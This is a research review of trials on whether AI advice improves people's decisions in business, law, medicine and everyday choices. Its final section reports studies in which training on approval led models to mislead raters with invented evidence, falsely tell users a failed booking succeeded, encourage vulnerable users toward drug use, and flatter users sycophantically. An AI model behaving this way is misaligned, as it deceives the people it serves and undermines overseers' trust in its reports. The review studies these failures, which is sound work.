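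David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that there is some evidence human coaches can help those who lack it. He estimated that the WhatsApp adviser cost only a few dollars per person after development, and thought a few changes could make it helpful to the great majority of owners. The Kenyan trial did not include coaches. Researchers could test whether coaches help by giving every owner the AI and a random half of them a coach to help choose among its suggestions.

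## Does AI help people with legal problems get better results?

Otis and colleagues measured the Kenyan business owners' profits, but nobody appears to have completed a similar trial in law, giving AI help to a random group of people with real legal problems and then checking who won, settled or kept their home. Such a trial is possible, since researchers in Massachusetts once randomly assigned different kinds of legal help to tenants facing eviction. The results would matter to many people. According to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026), one in six people with a legal dispute in the past two years had used an AI chatbot to discuss it or draft complaints.

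Existing studies measure how well people do legal work with AI, how willing they are to act on its advice, or how court cases have turned out since ChatGPT appeared.

### Reviewing debt cases

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. Only 6% of people sued over debts in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so for most of them the main protection against a faulty claim is the court's own check. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over and whether the company suing can prove that it owns the debt.

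Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They concluded that the court should have refused 4% outright, reduced the amount in 10% and asked for corrections in 32%. They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that searches case files, which average about 55 pages. For each requirement, it recommends whether to accept the company's evidence and shows the passages it relied on, highlighted in the original documents.

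The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case, and the researchers compared their answers with the majority view of three trained reviewers. The accuracy and time figures in the first two rows of the table are approximations calculated from the published results.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
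|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the average requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Claims with a fatal defect rejected | 73% | 82% |
| Requests for too much money caught | 61% | 94% |
| Claims without a fatal defect accepted | 82% | 91% |

The assistant cut errors by nearly half and saved about a minute and a half per case. It helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment.

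The benefit is less certain for the people being sued. Only 11 of each group's 204 case reviews involved a claim with a fatal defect. Students with the assistant rejected the claim in nine of those reviews, compared with eight for students without it. The assistant also helped students accept about 17 more claims that had no such defect, which is fairer to the companies suing but doesn't protect debtors. The best sign that debtors could benefit is that students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, while students without it caught 11.

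Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce nearly 800 reviews, but the paper analyzes 408 and doesn't explain the difference. Because each student reviewed several cases, the results may also depend more on a few good or careless students than the significance tests reflect.

Students with the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without it judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. In the earlier trial, where physicians diagnosed written cases, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who used it. One possible reason for this difference is that the students could check a highlighted quotation much faster than they could find it themselves.

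The assistant might make a bigger difference in the real court. Staff there have less time than the students had, have no standard checklist, and seldom reject a claim. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with fatal defects, and the court had granted all six. But staff have far more experience than the students, and after months of use they might stop checking the assistant's recommendations.

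### Other trials of legal work

Earlier trials mostly found that AI made legal work faster without making it better. Worledge and colleagues describe a trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz in which 59 law students were given drafting assignments. Access to GPT-4 saved them a lot of time but had little or no effect on the quality of their work.

The way AI presents its help can also affect how fast people work. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find passages in legal complaints and judge how good the complaints were. The students were given AI highlighting in the text, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and students who had both saved less time than those who had only highlighting. Faster work might let a legal aid office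 take on more clients, but the experiment included no clients.

Two studies of people who advise the public offer somewhat more direct evidence. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot for caseworkers who help people with public benefits such as Medicaid. The chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios. More accurate answers could help families claim the benefits they are legally entitled to, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether any family received more.

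The other study was a pilot of AI tools in legal aid, in which a random subset of participants also got extra training and support. Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap* reports that 88% of that subset said AI had a positive effect, compared with 62% of those with standard access. Both groups had the AI tools, so the comparison shows only the value of the extra training and support, based on participants' own ratings.

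Researchers have followed real cases in trials of a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that US judges can consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Nielsen and colleagues review two of these trials. In Dane County, Wisconsin, preliminary results showed that the score had little effect on judges' decisions. In Polk County, Iowa, it increased both lenient and harsh decisions, with no corresponding change in reoffending. These trials show that courts can randomize computer-generated advice and track the outcomes, although a risk score is very different from a chatbot that helps a tenant answer a lawsuit.

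### Would people act on a chatbot's legal advice?

People seem willing to act on legal advice from an LLM, at least when they don't know where it came from. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 100 UK adults 18 legal problems, each with advice from either ChatGPT or a lawyer. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 9.

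The researchers told half of the participants, chosen at random, whether each piece of advice came from ChatGPT or a lawyer. The other half rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people produced a smaller gap in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82). Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally, mainly because knowing that lawyers had written the advice led them to rate it higher.

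These results are ratings, and nobody had to act on the advice. Schneiders and colleagues also did not check whether the advice was right. In one of their examples, a person building a metal fence says that the council has refused permission and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed ChatGPT might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

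The comparison was not entirely fair to lawyers either. Only three took part, all unpaid, and they had to fit their advice into a short summary, which lawyers rarely do for clients.

### What court records show

More people are now suing without a lawyer in US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases, or roughly 23,000 a year, involved someone without a lawyer. By 2025 the share was 16.8%, or 41,490 cases. People filed another 29,323 in 2026 up to May, according to *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026).

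The increase came almost entirely from people bringing lawsuits rather than defending against them. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in specialized areas such as patents. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers, through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

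The outcomes of these cases changed much less than the number of cases did. The table shows the outcomes of cases that involved self-represented people and ended within 180 days.

| Result | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The 180-day limit makes the comparison fairer, because many recent cases haven't had time to finish. But it leaves out slower cases, including most that would reach a trial, so the figures can't show whether AI helps people whose claims get that far.

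### Why stable results could hide a benefit or a harm

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the records contain no comparison group. Shah and Levy call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They can compare cases before and after 2022, but the people bringing cases and the kinds of cases they bring may have changed.

*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, in Law360 Pulse, gives two examples of people suing without a lawyer. Nan Zhong contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations but could not find an attorney to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He and his son wrote the lawsuits with AI, and might not have filed them without it. He has since partly defeated an attempt to have one of them dismissed. In the other example, a woman filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, and the court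 threw out her case. The opposing lawyer believes that she used AI and that she would have won some money with an attorney.

Some cases like these could raise the overall figures while others lower them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that before AI, 1,000 people a year sue without a lawyer and 200 of them settle. After AI arrives, another 800 people a year sue without a lawyer. The same overall result could come about in two very different ways.

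| | Original 1,000 people | Additional 800 people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps | 300 settle | 100 settle; without AI, none would have sued | 400 of 1,800 (22%) |
| AI harms | 200 settle | 200 settle; with lawyers, 400 would have | 400 of 1,800 (22%) |

In the first row, AI produces 200 extra settlements, but the settlement rate barely rises because the newcomers have weaker cases. In the second row, AI persuades 800 people with strong cases to go without a lawyer, and half of those who would have settled get nothing. Court records would show a rate of 22% either way.

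The number of cases with lawyers has stayed roughly constant, which is some evidence against the second possibility, though new clients could have replaced those who left. If most of the additional people would otherwise never have sued, even an unchanged success rate means more people are getting something. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, but the records analyzed do not show whether the terms were good.

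### Complaints that look AI-written

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson tried to separate people who used AI from those who did not. He looked at civil rights and other statutory cases in which people represented themselves, and flagged complaints with three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain favored words and a varied vocabulary. The main analysis covers complaints that people wrote freely rather than on a court form.

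The flagged complaints cited more law but did worse. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0%. Among the few cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% and the others won 8.4%, but with about three wins in 47 cases and 28 in 333, the numbers are too small to draw a conclusion from that difference by itself.

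The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI damaged anyone's case, because people chose whether to use it. Those with weak claims may have been more likely to use it, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of writing a complaint used to discourage people with weak claims, and that a chatbot that agrees with its user may now encourage them.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. AI-style complaints became more common each year, so the flagged cases are probably newer on average. Cohen-Sasson's comparison includes only finished cases, and the newer ones among these are more likely to have finished quickly, often through an early dismissal. Comparing complaints filed in the same month, after the same number of days, would reduce this problem. The flags are also imperfect. Some complaints from before ChatGPT had all the signs of AI writing,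 and the flags would miss people who used a chatbot only for research.

### The Georgetown reply

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attributed too much of the rise in lawsuits to AI. Household debt and missed payments were growing over the same years, and people in financial trouble often can't afford a lawyer. In 2025, when filings rose most, the federal government was cutting back the agencies that enforce consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

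Self-represented lawsuits also rose around the 2008 financial crisis, long before chatbots. Georgetown Law puts that rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while Law360 Pulse puts it at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Both are well below the recent increase, which was almost 80% above the earlier average. Economic hardship may explain part of the recent increase, but probably not all of it.

Another objection in the reply is that AI detectors make many mistakes, especially with writing by non-native English speakers. This is a fair worry about any single complaint but a weaker objection to the overall trend. If the detector often mistook ordinary legal writing for AI, it would have flagged more than one of the 800 older complaints.

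Georgetown Law points out that self-represented people now lose less often and settle more often. Shah and Levy treat this as little change. But judges also dismiss slightly more of self-represented people's cases. Losses and dismissals together fell from about 79% to 76%, so any improvement is small. Economic hardship and weaker enforcement would also have changed which cases reached court, making it even harder to tell whether AI contributed.

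### Trials under way in Los Angeles

Stanford University researchers are working with the Los Angeles court on trials that follow real cases. The trial furthest along concerns eviction. In 2023, more than half of tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. About 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with 14% of tenants.

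*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) tests clearer paper notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. The researchers plan to count how many tenants file an answer, how many find a lawyer, and how many cases end in a default judgment, a dismissal or a writ of possession, the order that allows an eviction to go ahead. A trial of AI help would need to measure the same outcomes, though this one does not test AI. The registered plan was to send the notices from April to September 2026 and finish the trial by the end of 2027.

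The same team is piloting three AI tools: one that asks people about their situation and directs them to suitable legal help, an online platform for settling disputes, and the assistant for checking default judgments. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of the assistant in the court to examine its long-term effects and what happens to the cases afterward.

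## Why can good advice fail to produce good decisions?

AI advice improves a decision only if the person gives the AI the relevant information, the AI gives the right advice, and the person recognizes that it is right and acts on it. Even then, acting on it may not change the outcome, for instance because the person would have recovered anyway.

Modest losses at each step compound into a large overall loss. Suppose 1,000 people would all decide wrongly without help. The figures are invented, and each percentage applies only to people who got through the previous step.

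| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Person describes the problem well enough | 80% | 800 |
| AI gives the right advice | 90% | 720 |
| Person accepts it | 75% | 540 |
| Person acts on it | 80% | 432 |
| Action changes what happens | 50% | 216 |

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, but only 22% of the people it advises benefit, even though all of them would otherwise have decided wrongly. Making the AI perfect would help 24 more people per 1,000. Raising the share who accept right advice from 75% to 90% would help 43 more per 1,000. A real trial would probably find a gain smaller than 22 percentage points, because it would also include people who would have decided correctly without the AI. The AI can't improve their decisions, and it may lead some of them to change a right decision to a wrong one.

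In earlier trials, good advice failed at different steps. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using the models named a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. The Kenyan clinical officers often only partly followed urgent alerts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people liked the AI's advice about a donation, but it did not change how much they gave. Even accepting a right answer can be the problem, as it was for the Turkish students who got solutions when hints would have served them better.

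### What people leave out

People seem to describe their symptoms less well to an AI than to a doctor. Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of imagined symptoms, and told them at random that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. The imagined complaints were unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, according to the University of Würzburg, which led the study. Reports written for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgently the person needed care. They were also about five words shorter, at about 228 characters compared with 255, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*. The experiment did not test whether this small difference would lead to worse advice.

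An AI can make up for a vague description by asking questions, but it may give advice before it gets the answers. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent messages from four scripted patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply included advice on home care. One patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin shot.

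Adding a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the number of conversations with premature advice from nine to zero. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. The study shows that developers can change when a model gives advice. It had no human users, so it doesn't show that patients would make better decisions as a result.

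### Are people and AI better together?

After the AI answers, the person has to decide whether to believe it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of which used AI that predates today's chatbots. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (0.07 to 0.39).

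The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, people with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of people alone or AI alone. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 standard deviations above it, although the confidence interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person creating something can supply the ideas and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

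Choosing well between two answers takes skill. In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, an AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could probably tell when the AI was wrong, while people who were bad at spotting fake reviews could not. Across the whole meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This also fits Otis and colleagues' explanation of why advice helped only the stronger businesses in Kenya.

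An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same shortfall in a review of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, perhaps because small experiments with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

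For someone deciding whether to consult an AI, the more useful comparison is between people who get AI advice and people who decide alone. On average, people decide better with the advice. Comparing their decisions with those of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, shows how much good advice people fail to use. If the pattern holds, they will fail to use more of it as AI becomes better than them at more kinds of decisions.

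### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

To measure how well people judge advice, researchers usually have them answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. When the two answers differ, people should ideally switch if only the AI is right and keep their answer if only they are right. Researchers count how often people do each.

The study of 46 skin doctors, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, reports both measures:

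| First answers | Cases | Doctor's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, LLM right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Doctor right, LLM wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |

The doctors rejected correct advice about as often as they accepted wrong advice. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the LLM was usually right when it disagreed with them. If the number of disagreements in which the LLM was right had been swapped with the number in which the doctors were right, accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates would have gained them about 31 correct answers and lost them about 60. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at each question twice.

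Citations may have made wrong advice harder to resist. Doctors kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the LLM's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. But the researchers did not vary the citations at random, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible in other ways.

A randomized experiment gives stronger evidence that people accept wrong advice. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to work out which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. They randomly assigned each person to use either a search tool built on GPT-3.5 or an ordinary search engine. They chose the last pair because GPT-3.5 often gave the wrong cargo space for one of the cars.

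| | LLM search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choices, last pair | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

On the last pair, all 27 people who got a wrong answer from the LLM chose the wrong car, and all 24 who got accurate information chose the right one. Nobody who received a wrong answer searched again to check it. The two groups rated their tools equally reliable, which suggests the LLM users did not notice the mistake.

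The 47% is a poor estimate of how often LLM search misleads people in general, because the researchers picked a question the model tended to get wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people may catch few of those that remain, especially if the tool has been right every time so far.

### Making the advice harder to ignore

If people ignore good advice, one remedy is to make them look at it. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that studies how people make decisions, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). BIT randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first had no LLM, the second could consult one, and the third had to consult one before answering. The fourth had to consult a version that asked questions about their reasoning and did not give answers. All the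 LLMs were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each scenario tested a well-known bias. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. The hotel booking was nonrefundable and had cost half of them $300 and the other half $30. The amount should not affect the choice, but without an LLM, people who had paid more were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel.

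The table shows how far an irrelevant detail swayed each group, so smaller numbers are better. The figures are approximate and based on the published estimates. The third row is in births per day, and the others are in percentage points.

| Irrelevant detail | No LLM | Optional | Required | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on a room | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Bad luck on the more reliable route to an airport | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
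| Random number shown before a guess at US births per day | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra magazine subscription that is plainly bad value | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

The required LLM significantly reduced the first three biases but made the fourth about three times as large. BIT found that the LLM could correctly identify the bad-value subscription as a sales trick and still recommend the option that the trick promotes. The optional LLM significantly reduced only the effect of the random number and also worsened the magazine bias. The reflective version did not significantly reduce any of the four.

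Making people consult the LLM therefore increased the influence of its bad advice as well as its good. It also didn't appear to teach them anything. When BIT took the LLMs away and gave everyone new scenarios about money already spent and bad-value options, the groups were about equally biased.

Uneven dropout makes all these results less certain. Among people without an LLM, 6% left before the end, compared with 17% in the optional group, 30% in the required group and 35% in the reflective group. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

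### Warning people about possible mistakes

Highlighting the uncertain parts of an LLM's answer can improve people's decisions if it draws attention to the actual mistake. In a second car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an LLM search tool and randomly assigned some of them to see uncertain measurements highlighted in red. On the pair designed to mislead the model, 53% of those who saw red highlights chose correctly, compared with 26% of those who saw plain text. With green highlights added for high-confidence measurements, 58% chose correctly. The red highlights also led more people to search again.

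The researchers had set up the tool so that its wrong figures would usually be its uncertain ones. An LLM can also give wrong figures with high confidence, and highlighting would not help with those. Even with accurate warnings, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

Highlighting did less well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had made wrong half the time. One group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with a reminder to check it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an argument for an answer without the answer itself.

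| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to check | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both helped people resist wrong advice. People also seemed to take less of the right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between resisting wrong advice and taking right advice, but not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task, and people found the advice less helpful with each of them.

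In this experiment, the highlights marked words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. A word can get a low probability because there are other ways to phrase the same claim, so the highlighted words need not be the mistaken ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors.

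### Asking questions and helping people reason

Asking people questions can help an AI give better advice, but it also makes them less critical of that advice. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people judged recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. This group accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, but also accepted 52% of recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, while the other group spent 81.

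People were especially likely to miss mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about. Someone who had just said they wanted to install the lock themselves might overlook that it would arrive a week too late.

The researchers used LLMs to prepare the recommendations in advance, so the experiment did not test whether asking questions improves recommendations. At these rates, an assistant that asks questions would have to make about a quarter fewer mistakes just to keep the number of mistakes people accept from rising. Interviewing users improved the AI's diagnoses in Google's Fitbit study, but that study did not measure which diagnoses people accepted.

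An AI can also comment on a person's reasoning and leave the decision to them. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people build investment portfolios with two assistants. One recommended funds, and the other gave feedback on the reasons people wrote for their own choices. The feedback led to slightly better decisions, while the recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were about evenly split on which assistant they preferred. With so few people, the difference in decisions might not appear in a larger trial.

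The clearest improvement came from an LLM that helped groups discuss a decision. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups reached the correct decision without a facilitator, compared with 26 of 46 when an LLM worked with individual members and 26 of 46 when it worked with the whole group. Across both versions, the odds of a correct decision were 1.28 to 5.64 times as high as without a facilitator (95% confidence interval). The trial did not compare the LLM with a human facilitator or a printed list of discussion questions, either of which might have helped just as much.

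## What do these results imply for how AI is trained to be helpful?

Developers train AI to give advice partly on judgments of its answers. If people judge an answer before they know whether it helped, this training could produce advice that people like more but that helps them no more. Results from two trials fit this concern. People used Limbic's therapy app far more than a matching workbook, but their symptoms did not improve more. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, most people who got personal advice from GPT-4o followed it, but the group had no lasting gain in well-being over people who had discussed a hobby. Neither trial compared ways of training an AI, however, so the case against training on approval needs other evidence.

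### How helpfulness training works

An LLM first learns to predict text, and developers then usually have it imitate examples of good answers. Helpfulness training comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. The LLM writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
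2. They train another model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. The LLM writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the LLM so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Developers need the reward model because the LLM writes far more answers during training than people could read.

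Some developers vary this method by having another LLM make the choices, and some train the LLM directly on the choices without a reward model. Others use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in an app.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: what developers want, such as a correct answer; what people approve of when they have little time; and what the reward model predicts they will approve of. Training directly raises only the reward model's score, and developers hope that approval and correctness will rise with it.

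Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates shopping advice at that moment is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and that the AI has just influenced that prediction. An answer that makes a product sound better than it is can therefore earn a higher rating than an honest one.

### How much of a higher rating reaches the outcome?

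Suppose an LLM writes 16 answers to someone's question, and the developer keeps the one that the person would rate highest. This is a crude stand-in for training, but like training, it favors whatever people approve of. Both ratings and final outcomes are measured here in standard deviations from the average answer. If ratings follow a bell-shaped curve, the chosen answer's rating will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average.

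The effect on the outcome depends on r, the correlation between ratings and outcomes. If the two are jointly normal, an answer rated z standard deviations above average has an expected outcome r × z standard deviations above average. The best-rated answer has an expected z of 1.77, so picking it improves the outcome by an average of 1.77 × r standard deviations.

| Correlation between rating and outcome | Gain in rating | Gain in outcome |
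|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.18 |
| −0.1 | 1.77 | −0.18 |

A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell these cases apart. With a correlation of 0.1, the advice improves only a tenth as much as it appears to. It gets worse only if the correlation is negative, which could happen if people give their highest ratings to answers that wrongly tell them a symptom is harmless.

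The correlation in this calculation is across different answers to the same person's question, and it is hard to measure. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how users and clinicians rated the same conversations, but they compared conversations with different people, some of whom may rate everything highly. To measure the right correlation, researchers would have to give many similar people different answers to the same question and follow up with all of them.

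The standard deviations also measure the spread among answers, which may be small. If all 16 answers would leave the person about equally well off, there would be very little to gain even with a perfect correlation.

The calculation also assumes that the correlation stays the same as ratings rise. This is the most doubtful assumption, because training rewards anything that raises the score, including hiding mistakes from the people who judge the answers.

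### Models that learned to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested this with small LLMs from 2023, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Both tasks had known right answers. The researchers paid people to judge whether the models' answers were correct, and gave them three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

After RLHF, the share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but correctness barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong answers. On questions about a passage, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs, it rose from 30% to 48%, even though people spent slightly longer checking the trained model's work.

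The trained model supported its wrong answers to questions about a passage with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests people wrote to check them. Across the programs in the study, people's judgments correlated with actual correctness at 0.49. Even with that correlation, not much of the gain in approval carried over to correctness.

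The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The same kind of training worked better with a better reward, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem. Current models are much more capable than those in the study, so the study is weak evidence of how often they mislead people.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), examined training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other LLMs. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the trained chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded.

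In another setting, simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. After training, it encouraged those users and behaved properly with the rest, using clues about their personalities to tell them apart. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in the chatbot.

When Williams and colleagues had another LLM remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. The researchers had designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the study shows what behavior this training can produce, but not how often real users would encounter it.

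In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had become sycophantic. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update also included other changes, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

### Does sycophancy lead to worse decisions?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. People tend to like being agreed with, so training models on their approval could easily encourage sycophancy.

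Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, according to their 2025 preprint.

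The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after talking to the sycophantic version.

| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

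People preferred the version that left them less willing to make amends. But nobody judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some people may have had little to apologize for. The other experiments used written disputes in which readers of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. When participants wrote to the other side, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

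Cheng and colleagues set the models' behavior with instructions, so they tested the effects of sycophancy, not of the training that may cause it. They also had no neutral version, so part of the gap may have arisen because the disapproving version made people doubt themselves.

In an additional experiment on conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral versions of the AI among 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or find it harder to see that person's side, than people who had used the neutral version. These results don't directly conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but they suggest that sycophancy may do less harm when the alternative is a neutral AI.

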